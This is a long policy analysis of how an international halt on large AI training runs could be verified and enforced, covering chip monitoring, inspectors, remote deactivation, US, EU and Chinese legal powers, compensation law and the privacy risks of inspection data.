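Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would calculate hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints, for all the data going in or out. Any change to the data would change the hash, but inspectors couldn't reconstruct the data from it. Inspectors would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Later, inspectors could pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure site, where the computations would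 be re-run. By the same kind of calculation as above, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of revealing that 0.1% of the records were false, however many records there were.

The operator could monitor the fibre that carries the hashes to make sure nothing else reaches the inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) suggested a similar "digital perimeter" around a cluster, as part of a scheme that also includes inspectors, cameras and limits on connections.

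Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. A working device would stop the operator from getting a secretly trained model out of the data centre, as long as there was no other way to remove it, such as carrying it out on a disk. It wouldn't directly stop the secret training, and the operator might be content to use the model inside the data centre.

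Inspectors could learn more by tapping the connections inside the cluster, over which the groups of chips exchange their adjustments. But some of these connections are inside the same package as the chips, so tapping them all would require redesigning the hardware. The taps would also be of little use if the operator encrypted the traffic and kept the key.

A more ambitious cryptographic tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which could let an operator prove mathematically that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Making such a proof takes far more computation than the calculation itself, and nobody appears to have made one for anything close to a frontier training run.

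All these methods check which calculations the chips did, but not whether the answers were dangerous. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for harmful research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a more intrusive option, in which software would screen every prompt and answer for forbidden research. Even this screening would work only if it covered nearly all the clusters capable of running such a model, and running one takes relatively few chips.

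### Cameras and resident inspectors

Because each technical method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends six largely independent layers of checks, all of which a cheat would have to get past. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and external sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These three could start soon because they need little new technology, but it's hard to say how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A cheat could probably evade the technical layers until researchers had done much more work on them.

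Cameras and inspectors on site would help protect the other methods. A camera can record someone adding a cable, opening a server or removing a sensor, though it can't show what a chip is calculating. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show if someone has opened them. This is the most mature of the technologies, but AI operators would have to let cameras into rooms they normally keep secret.

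Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the chip register, check the cables, test the meters and supervise the recording of permitted work. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work.

Private companies in some industries are already subject to this kind of supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is present. But those inspectors work for the companies' own government, while many inspectors under MIRI's draft would work for a rival government.

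Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty day and night at a thousand sites would take about 10,000 people, if each post needed five people to cover all the shifts. Ten thousand sites would take about 100,000 people, which is another reason to move chips into fewer places.

### Switching chips off remotely

Article VII also mentions remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if it couldn't verify what they were doing. The simplest version is a command that shuts a chip down, but an operator could defeat it by disconnecting the chip from the network.

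Offline licensing avoids this weakness. Each chip would need a digital licence that allowed it to run for a limited time or a limited number of operations. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the operator loaded a new one with a valid signature. This would happen even if the chip was disconnected, or had been smuggled and nobody knew where it was.

Inspectors might renew a chip's licence only after other checks, such as seeing signed logs of its recent work. In a milder version, the operator would issue its own licences from a few computers that inspectors could watch. The inspectors would then know how many chips were in use but couldn't turn them off.

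The design also determines who holds power. The United States or China could protect its own clusters by voting no if the Executive Council had to agree before disabling a chip. If the Council instead had to agree before renewing a licence, either country could shut down the other's clusters by voting against renewal, which makes the system open to abuse.

Offline licensing isn't ready for this use. The chip has to enforce the licence against its owner, so any flaw that lets the owner replace the basic software would also let them remove the licence check. Millions of existing chips would need an update or extra hardware, and operators with more to hide would be less willing to install either.

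### What inspectors could rely on now

Scher and colleagues think current chips are too insecure for remote monitoring, so until better technology exists, verification would probably require keeping people on site at all times or switching the chips off.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that good mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready in months. The estimate assumes an opponent with a state's resources that would face serious consequences if caught cheating. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since, so in November 2025 they still considered two to five years the most relevant estimate. They think that adding the technology to existing chips might then take another one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips, while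 producing new chips might take four. The whole process could therefore take three to nine years.

The 2026 power tests offer some hope of a shorter wait, because external sensors don't rely on the chip's own security. But researchers would have to show that the sensors work on thousands of chips at once, even when the operator is trying hard to defeat them.

Inspectors can easily check that chips are switched off, because the chips draw no power, give off no heat and have visibly unplugged cables. The draft would concentrate chips in a limited number of facilities, where someone could cut the power to a whole site from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that governments could stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules even if every other method failed.

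Switching the chips off would also be very expensive. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that it would remove the economic benefits of running existing models, and so make countries less willing to accept limits. The paper's alternative is to give inspectors full access to everything the chips run. Few companies or governments would like either option, and a government that found both unacceptable might not join.

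Military and intelligence clusters would be the hardest case. The draft allows lighter treatment for sensitive sites, which means more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. But automated checks are the least proven methods, so checks would be weakest at the sites where a government could most easily keep a secret.

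## What legal powers would a shutdown and a sales register need?

Inspectors would need legal authority that the courts will uphold to enter a US data centre or make its owner switch anything off. Most of the largest known data centres are in the United States, where the president already has broad powers over trade and industry. These powers extend far beyond the country's borders, but they give the president little control over chips that Americans own and use within the country.

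### What an American president can already do

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department license or forbid the export of AI chips, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. The department also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and used that authority in 2020 to stop TSMC from making advanced processors for Huawei. In January 2025 it set quotas on how many AI chips most countries could buy, but the Trump administration dropped that rule before companies had to comply.

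Export law could therefore provide much of the legal basis for registering chip sales outside the United States, with or without the Chip Security Act. But a sale within the United States isn't an export. Renting a chip in Ohio to a customer in Singapore generally doesn't count as one either, because the chip doesn't leave the country.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, once he declares an emergency, investigate, regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property, including its use. However, the threat must come mainly from outside the United States, and a foreign country or citizen must have some interest in the property. A Huawei-owned cluster in Texas would probably qualify. The act would be much harder to apply to a cluster that belongs to an American company and worries people because of what that company might build. The president could cite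 the company's foreign investors, or the danger from a Chinese rival, and hope that judges deferred to him.

They may be less willing to do so after the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Six of the nine justices ruled that the Act does not let a president impose tariffs. Three of the six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, added that a president who claims a power of such economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it, even in an emergency. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the Act's words was enough to decide the case.

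The Act's text would support a ban on using chips better than it supported the tariffs, since it lists "prohibit" and "use" but never mentions tariffs. The objection from Roberts and his two colleagues would still apply, because a president would be closing a whole industry under a law Congress wrote to deal with foreign threats.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic companies. It lets the president make them put government contracts first, and it provides loans and purchases to expand production. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that before using the power over contracts, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get it without serious disruption to the civilian market. A president could perhaps use this power to direct AI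 chips to the armed forces. Using it to keep everyone from training models would be hard to justify, because the Act is meant to increase production.

Two other parts of the Act are more useful. One lets the government demand reports from industry, and President Biden used it to justify the reporting duties described below. The other lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. AI companies that wanted to pause together might need that protection, since competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production.

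The Act would be a poor fit for a permanent chip register, however, because it expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to 11 December. President Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

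A bill to renew the Act for five years passed its House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. It would let the president use the contract power only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president could meet that condition by declaring an emergency, but the bill shows that both parties want to narrow the power.

None of these laws lets the president take over a data centre. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. He relied on his own authority as president instead of a statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*.

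Congress would have to pass a new law before the government could cap private training runs or require American owners to register their chips and either move covered clusters into declared facilities or close them. Congress almost certainly has the constitutional power to pass such a law, because chips and computing services are sold across state lines. The president could act alone only on computers the government runs, by ordering the armed forces and civilian agencies to stop their large training runs.

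### The reporting rules of 2023 and 2024

The United States came closest to tracking large training runs under Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, noted that this threshold was higher than any developer had reached at the time. Training Grok 4 later took about five times that many operations.

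The order set the limit a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such a model might help someone design a pathogen. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was open to exempting biological models from his ban. He fears an AI that acts against humanity on its own, while the order was partly about how people might misuse AI.

The order also required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, if its chips were in one data centre and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. It did not limit what owners could do with these clusters. The reporting threshold is between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on whether one counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations, which is more than three thousand times MIRI's threshold of 16.

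On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a second set of duties, this time for compute providers. Providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a report would contain the customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, internet addresses, and means and source of payment.

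The proposal covered only foreign customers because it relied on the emergency powers act. An American company could have rented the same chips for the same training run without anyone reporting it. The proposal was also vague about which models counted. Lu points out that it did not explain how a provider should judge whether a model could aid cyberattacks. To find out, the provider might have had to look at the customer's data, which raises constitutional problems.

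A bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 went further. It required large compute providers to identify American customers too, and to be able to shut down any computing resources a customer was using to train or run a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had not finished the customer-identification rule by then, and no final version appears to have followed, so providers never had to comply. The department also did not finish a rule, proposed in September 2024, that would have required quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters. The customer-identification rule rested partly on an order from Trump's first term, which he did not revoke. A later administration could therefore probably revive the identity checks without asking Congress, but it would need a new order or a statute to bring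 back the reports on American developers.

This history suggests that governments can introduce reporting quickly but that reporting is fragile when it depends on one president. MIRI's agreement might have to last for decades.

### Halting construction instead

In 2026 American politicians began trying to stop data-centre construction, mostly for reasons that have little to do with dangerous AI. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on 14 July. Her executive order bars the state for up to a year from approving environmental permits for large new data centres while officials write new standards, according to CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. She wants to protect residents from higher electricity bills, noise and water shortages.

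WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the order applies to data centers above 50 megawatts, and that the state legislature passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt limit. Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill. Tech:NYC, a group that represents companies including Google and Meta, said companies would move their investments elsewhere. A plumbers' and pipefitters' union objected to the loss of jobs.

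New Mexico may follow. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause large new projects on her first day, and that legislators are drafting a moratorium that could last 18 months. When four Democrats first proposed one in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". Opposition grew around Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. The chair of the state House's finance committee, an early backer of the project, now supports a moratorium because of complaints about electricity prices and water.

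The reasons given for the federal bill are much closer to Yudkowsky's. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in March 2026, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%.

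The bill would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips usually need. The ban would last until Congress passed laws that required government approval of AI products before release, gave workers a share of the gains, and prevented new data centres from raising consumers' bills or harming the environment. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections, and would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, finances and wages. The bill does not require these reports to include the number or type of chips, so they would not amount to a chip register.

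A moratorium on construction would not stop anyone from training models on existing clusters. Colossus 2 could be used for a training run larger than Grok 4's the day after the bill became law. New York's limit would also let a developer build a 49-megawatt data centre, with room for roughly 49,000 H100-equivalents. At half speed, those chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. The state would refuse permits for a larger data centre, even one used only to store photographs.

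Over several years a federal construction ban could matter much more, because developers have relied on ever larger clusters to train each generation of models. They might build abroad instead, but the bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so the export ban would at first cover nearly the whole world. Other governments would have a strong reason to adopt similar rules, and Huawei would gain many new customers.

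The moratorium bill's prospects have improved since March, when the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with the interior secretary that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag" to China. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, in which data centres were a major issue. On 17 November several current and incoming House members called on Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

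These campaigns could help supporters of a shutdown by showing that voters will accept limits on the industry. But someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use may be satisfied once the owner installs better cooling. That person has no particular reason to support international inspections or a ban on training.

### Would the owners have to be paid?

The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Seizing something is the clearest case, but courts also treat some regulations and some forced entries as takings. The closest precedents involve raisins, farms and cable television:

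| Measure | Closest case | What the government had done | Supreme Court's ruling | Likely result for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing them | *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) | Demanded part of growers' raisin crop | Taking | Compensation almost certain |
| Stationing inspectors beside them | *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) | Let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year | Taking | Probably none, if access is a reasonable licence condition |
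| Attaching official equipment | *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) | Made landlords accept cable-television equipment | Taking | Compensation likely, but small |
| Forbidding a use | *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) | Refused permission for an office tower above a railway station | No taking | Usually none |
| Destroying them | *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) | Cut down diseased cedar trees to protect apple orchards | No taking | Uncertain |

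In *Cedar Point* the Court said that ordinary safety inspections could continue. The government may make access a condition of a licence if the condition relates to the danger and is roughly proportionate to it, and the Court gave inspections of nuclear material as an example. Congress would therefore be wise to require a licence to run a covered cluster. Even then, owners could cite *Horne*, in which the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special privilege that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop, and argue that using a computer is not a special privilege either. A Chinese inspector on duty day and night is also a bigger intrusion than an annual visit from an American official.

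Under *Loretto*, it may matter legally who owns the power meters and network taps. The Court suggested that the result might be different if the law required landlords to install equipment they owned. The government would therefore have a stronger legal position if operators owned the monitoring devices, but inspectors would trust the devices more if the inspectors owned them. New York ended up setting the landlords' compensation at one dollar, so it would probably be simplest to let the inspectors own the devices and pay the operators.

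A ban on large training runs would be the cheapest measure. To decide whether the owner is owed compensation, courts look at how much money the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the kind of action the government has taken. Under MIRI's draft the owner could still rent out the chips for inference, so the chips would keep some of their value. An even closer precedent than the railway station is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942, during the Second World War, the government ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful metals. The owners sued, and the Court ruled that they were owed nothing because the government had not taken the mines over.

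Switching every chip off indefinitely would give owners a better claim to compensation. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court required compensation where a rule removed all economic use of land, but warned that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless. That warning would help the government against claims over the chips. The buildings are fixed to land, but they could keep some economic use by housing ordinary servers. Pausing construction would be safer still for the government, because the Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

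It is harder to predict how a court would rule if a laboratory had to send its chips to someone else's data centre. The court could see this as a rule about where people may use dangerous equipment, or as a seizure, even though the laboratory still legally owned the chips. The ruling might depend on who ran the data centre and whether the laboratory could get its chips back.

Outright seizure would be very expensive. At about $31,000 each, the 1.2 million H100-equivalents in Colossus 2 would cost about $37 billion, more than the $30.4 billion the Defense Department requested for all its Defense Production Act work in 2027. Half of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents would cost more than $230 billion at the same price. Both estimates are probably too high for the chips, because newer models do more work per dollar and used ones sell for less, but they leave out the land, buildings and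 power equipment. The local county has authorised bonds of up to $165 billion for Project Jupiter alone.

A government might save a lot of money by banning large training runs before it bought the chips. Compensation normally means market value, and chips would be worth much less once a valid ban was in force. Owners would reply that the ban and the purchase were one project. Courts generally ignore a fall in price that the government's own project caused, so owners who won that argument could be paid what the chips were worth before the ban.

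A dispute over compensation wouldn't necessarily delay a shutdown. If Congress had authorised it, the government could usually act first and let the owners sue for payment later. This matters because supporters of a shutdown regard it as urgent. But Congress might hesitate to create a debt of unknown size.

### What the EU and China could do

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues counted three or four such models in March 2024. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect the weights from theft.

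The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company if it refuses.

This is a stronger power than any American regulator has over a finished model, but it would not stop training. The Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, so a developer could keep training in Texas and lose only its European customers. The Act also exempts research and military systems. Its threshold is ten times the size of the training runs MIRI wants to ban, and a model above it is legal if the developer meets the conditions.

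Europe already has part of a register of sites. Under a 2023 energy-efficiency law, owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough power for about 500 H100-equivalents, must report their electricity use and other figures each year. The reports don't list chips, and a cluster of 16 chips wouldn't appear at all, but they would give inspectors a useful place to start.

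The EU would need a new law to impose a compute cap. The Commission would have to propose it, and the European Parliament and national governments would have to agree. The AI Act took just over three years to pass this way. EU governments can act much faster in an economic emergency, as they did in 2022 when they capped the revenues of some electricity producers, but a court might not accept that the risk of superintelligence is the kind of emergency the treaties cover. Individual countries would decide whether to close military clusters, because national security remains their responsibility.

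China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. It already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many kinds of AI service to the public. It also controls the electricity grid, the main telecoms companies and permission to build large data centres. In 2025 regulators reportedly told Chinese technology companies to stop ordering certain Nvidia chips, without publishing a new law. China's constitution provides for compensation when the state takes private property, but Chinese courts can't strike down a statute that denies it.

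The closest precedent for a shutdown is China's campaign against bitcoin mining. In spring 2021 the country had nearly half of the world's mining capacity. The central government called for a crackdown in May, provinces cut off the mines' power, and by July researchers at Cambridge University estimated China's share at close to zero. By that autumn their estimate had risen to about a fifth, apparently because miners had restarted in secret. Both estimates are imprecise because they relied partly on internet addresses, which miners could disguise. The case suggests that China could close most of its known clusters within months, but that even a powerful government can miss a lot of hardware when its owners have a reason to hide it.

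This informal power is a drawback for an agreement with Washington. If Chinese officials can privately tell companies to stop buying chips, they can also privately lift a restriction. American negotiators would want published rules and on-site inspectors, since they could learn little from Chinese law about what the government allowed.

### From a treaty to a law that binds companies

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would bind governments, but companies own most of the chips. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Even then, the Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a treaty is enforceable in American courts only if its terms are meant to make it so or Congress passes a law to carry it out. A shutdown would need such a law anyway, to create criminal penalties and pay for inspectors.

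The president could instead ask both chambers to approve the agreement by simple majority. Congress approved the SALT I missile agreement this way in 1972. This avoids the two-thirds vote in the Senate but also requires approval by the House of Representatives. Under either route, the government would still have to pay for property it seized, because an international agreement can't override constitutional rights.

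The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long the process can take, even for a treaty that few people opposed in principle. The Senate approved it in April 1997. Congress passed the law to carry it out in October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue detailed rules for companies until the end of 1999. To meet the 120-day deadline in MIRI's draft, Congress would need to pass most of the necessary legislation before the agreement took effect.

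Congress also attached conditions to the convention. Companies could sue the United States if international inspectors damaged or took their property, and the president could refuse an inspection that threatened national security. The Pentagon would like a similar exception for AI, but that exception would let a president keep inspectors out of the clusters China most wanted to see. China would surely demand the same right.

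If the technical body later lowered the training limits, American courts might not treat its decision as law. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that new pesticide limits agreed by the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, did not bind the US government in its own courts. Congress would probably have to instruct an American agency to adopt each new AI limit by regulation. The agency could prepare a fast procedure in advance, but companies could still challenge its decisions, and a 30-day emergency limit might expire before the first hearing.

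China's legislature would also have to approve the agreement, though this would mostly be a formality once the leadership had agreed. In the EU, national governments would have to approve it and the European Parliament would probably have to consent, but MIRI's plan could begin without Europe.

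## What would the monitors learn, and how could their powers be misused?

Chip monitors would mostly collect information about companies and their machines. A chip register might show that a cloud company has 40,000 H100s at an address in Virginia, which a patient researcher could already estimate from satellite images. Monitors would get personal information mainly by checking cloud customers' identities, examining what the chips are running, and questioning people.

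### What each part would collect

The table covers MIRI's draft agreement and the identity checks on cloud customers that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

| Source | Information | People and organisations exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Buyer, type and number of chips, serial numbers | Chip companies, dealers, buyers |
| Location checks | Rough position of a chip | Chip owners |
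| Register of covered clusters | Address, chips, serial numbers, network links | Companies, universities, armed forces |
| Cloud identity checks | Name, address, telephone number, internet address, means of payment | Cloud customers, including individuals |
| Power and network meters | When chips are busy, and probably whether they are training | Operators |
| Declared and re-run work | Models, inputs and outputs | Operators, their customers, users of chatbots |
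| Reports on training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Training code, training data, copies of the model | Developers, anyone whose details are in the data |
| Cameras, interviews and whistleblowers | Faces, movements, statements | Employees, contractors, informants |

Even a cluster's power readings can reveal a company's secrets, because a competitor who knew when training started and how long it lasted could guess the size of the next model and when it would go on sale. An army could also use the register as a list of targets. Governments have accepted that risk before. START I included a classified agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites.

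The register itself poses little risk to individuals, since few people own seventeen H100s. Cloud identity checks affect more people, and the United States has started moving towards them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that Eastland describes as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off clusters that could train advanced models. A compute provider can hardly obey such a rule without identifying its customers. Nvidia supports legislation to give the department's new rules on remote access a firmer legal basis, according to CBS News.

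Inspectors would handle data about far more people if they examined the chips' work. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Re-running 0.01% of that work would mean processing about 250,000 prompts a day, some of them about illnesses, divorces or debts. Nobody would have to read the prompts, but they would have to be stored until the inspectors had chosen their sample, which would make these private conversations a target for theft.

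Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the training data open to inspectors could include health records, banking data, trade secrets and classified material. A patient whose records a hospital used to train a model would probably never learn that foreign officials could look at them.

### Who would see it

The technical body would receive the information first, but under Article X it would have to pass everything, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Both governments would want this because neither would trust an international agency to decide what they needed to know.

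Other members would have fewer inspection rights than the United States and China. If a German carmaker trained a medium-sized model, an American and a Chinese inspector would be on site and able to examine its code, but Germany would have no right to examine American or Chinese code. German companies already worry about losing designs to Chinese competitors, so the German government might see this as a serious drawback of joining.

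The rule on sharing everything also conflicts with other parts of the draft. The technical body can demand copies of a model both during training and once it is finished. Under Article XIII, governments get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but Article X would require the technical body to hand over whatever it received. Negotiators would have to decide which article prevails.

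The conflict is more dangerous for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai tells the technical body about a secret Chinese cluster. Article X is meant to protect her identity, but it also entitles China to all the body's information, including reports. She could report anonymously, but if only twelve people knew about the cluster, the details might still identify her. An American intelligence agency would similarly worry about handing over evidence that revealed how it found the cluster. The draft needs an exception to protect sources, but the two governments would then no longer see all the body's information.

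### What the safeguards cover

Article IV requires supervision when the technical body's staff look at training data, a log of who looked at what, and protection against copying. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. These are sensible rules against physical theft of data.

They do much less to stop an expert from remembering what she read. The inspectors who approve a training run must understand the code well enough to tell an approved technique from a new one, so they could also recognize and use a good idea in it. The draft would reduce this problem by limiting these runs to approved techniques, which would leave developers with fewer new ideas to hide. Details such as how a company selects its data could still be valuable.

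Outside training runs, the safeguards are mostly general promises. Scher and colleagues say that chip monitoring should be secure and narrow in scope "when possible", and that inspectors on a challenge inspection must take "absolute care" with sensitive information. Under the draft agreement, exposing a whistleblower without authorisation is a violation, but there is no penalty for an inspector who leaks a trade secret. There is also no deadline for deleting anything, although the agreement has no end date.

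The most valuable secrets would be the weights of existing frontier models. Once the ban took effect, nobody could legally train a better model, so a stolen copy would stay useful for much longer than it does today. The thief could also run it openly in a declared facility, since the draft allows existing models to keep running. Some of the monitoring would help prevent theft, because a device that records everything leaving a data centre makes it harder for anyone, including the inspectors, to smuggle out weights.

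### Spies among the inspectors

Organisations that hold this kind of information attract hackers. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would probably keep an American chip register, had to replace hundreds of computers after an attack that investigators traced to servers in China. In 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian intelligence agents who had parked next to the headquarters of the agency that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The attack failed, but it shows that a treaty member may try to hack the treaty's inspectors.

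Governments can also misuse inspections without breaking into anything. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. The inspection agency had left Iraq just before the American and British bombing of December 1998 and never returned. The country then had no UN weapons inspectors for almost four years.

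The temptation to spy would be at least as great in an American or Chinese data centre. A resident inspector could learn which military projects used the site, which engineers had money troubles, or where the cooling system was vulnerable. The inspected government would expect this, and could use the draft's lighter rules for sensitive facilities to limit inspectors' access.

Officials also find new uses for personal data after collecting it. American law allows the government to collect foreigners' communications for intelligence purposes. In a ruling made public in 2023, the court that oversees this surveillance said an FBI analyst had searched the collected data for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign activity to justify searching for them. Logs helped reviewers find the search, but only after it had happened.

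### What bank reporting suggests

The United States has made private companies report on their customers for more than fifty years. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and activity that looks suspicious. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports.

The evidence on the usefulness of bank reports is mixed. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that investigators typically followed up on about 4% of their suspicious activity reports in 2017. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search the database without telling the bank. The tax agency's criminal investigators have said that the main suspect had a bank report on file in more than four fifths of the cases they recommended for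 prosecution between 2021 and 2023. This doesn't show that the reports led to the cases, since anyone who handles a lot of cash may have one.

Banks file too many reports partly because the government can punish them for failing to report a criminal but rarely punishes them for reporting an innocent customer. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would give compute providers the same incentive, because they would have to judge whether a model might help with cyberattacks. A rule based on FLOP alone would leave less to their judgement.

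The bank files have also leaked. A Treasury official gave more than 2,000 suspicious activity reports to a journalist, who used them to show how large banks had kept moving money they suspected was illicit. The public benefited from that story, but the files also named people with no criminal convictions.

A chip register would be much smaller than the bank reporting system. Ten thousand sites updating their entries every 90 days would file about 40,000 updates a year, against 25 million bank reports. Bank reporting becomes a more worrying precedent if governments make cloud companies report on ordinary customers, or if the threshold stays fixed while technology changes. The $10,000 threshold for cash dates from the early 1970s, when that sum bought what more than $70,000 buys today, so inflation has brought many smaller transactions into the system without any vote in Congress. Faster chips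 could similarly push clusters with fewer chips over a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

### The power to say no

In 2025 the draft's founding governments, the United States and China, both used export licences as bargaining tools. Citing national security, the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under earlier export rules. In August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, a payment that did nothing to reduce any security risk from the chips. In April, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring licences to export certain rare-earth metals and magnets, and some carmakers abroad had to halt production when supplies ran short.

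MIRI's draft could give the United States and China similar power over medium-sized training runs throughout the coalition. If such runs need approval, an inspector from either country could refuse it during a trade dispute without giving a reason. A company could ask its government to complain, but the Executive Council could overrule the inspector only if both the United States and China agreed.

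Remote disabling would make such pressure more effective, because it would stop services that people already depend on. In a milder case in 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. If an international council voted to disable a company's chips, the company might have no court to go to.

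Scher and colleagues mention an even stronger way to make withdrawal harder, though they left it out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips. The switches would deter cheating, but a hacker who gained control of them could destroy a large part of a country's computing capacity, and a government planning a war might want to use them first.

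### The dispute over backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. The usual cautionary example is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could disable police access and keep the encryption, usually with less than an hour of computing. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 phones with the chip, but the project alarmed customers and few other people wanted one. It was of little use to the police, and the government gave up on it within about three years.

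Outsiders can also exploit access created for officials. In 2024 American authorities found that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and copied information that the companies had collected for court-ordered surveillance. The law required the companies to maintain systems for this surveillance.

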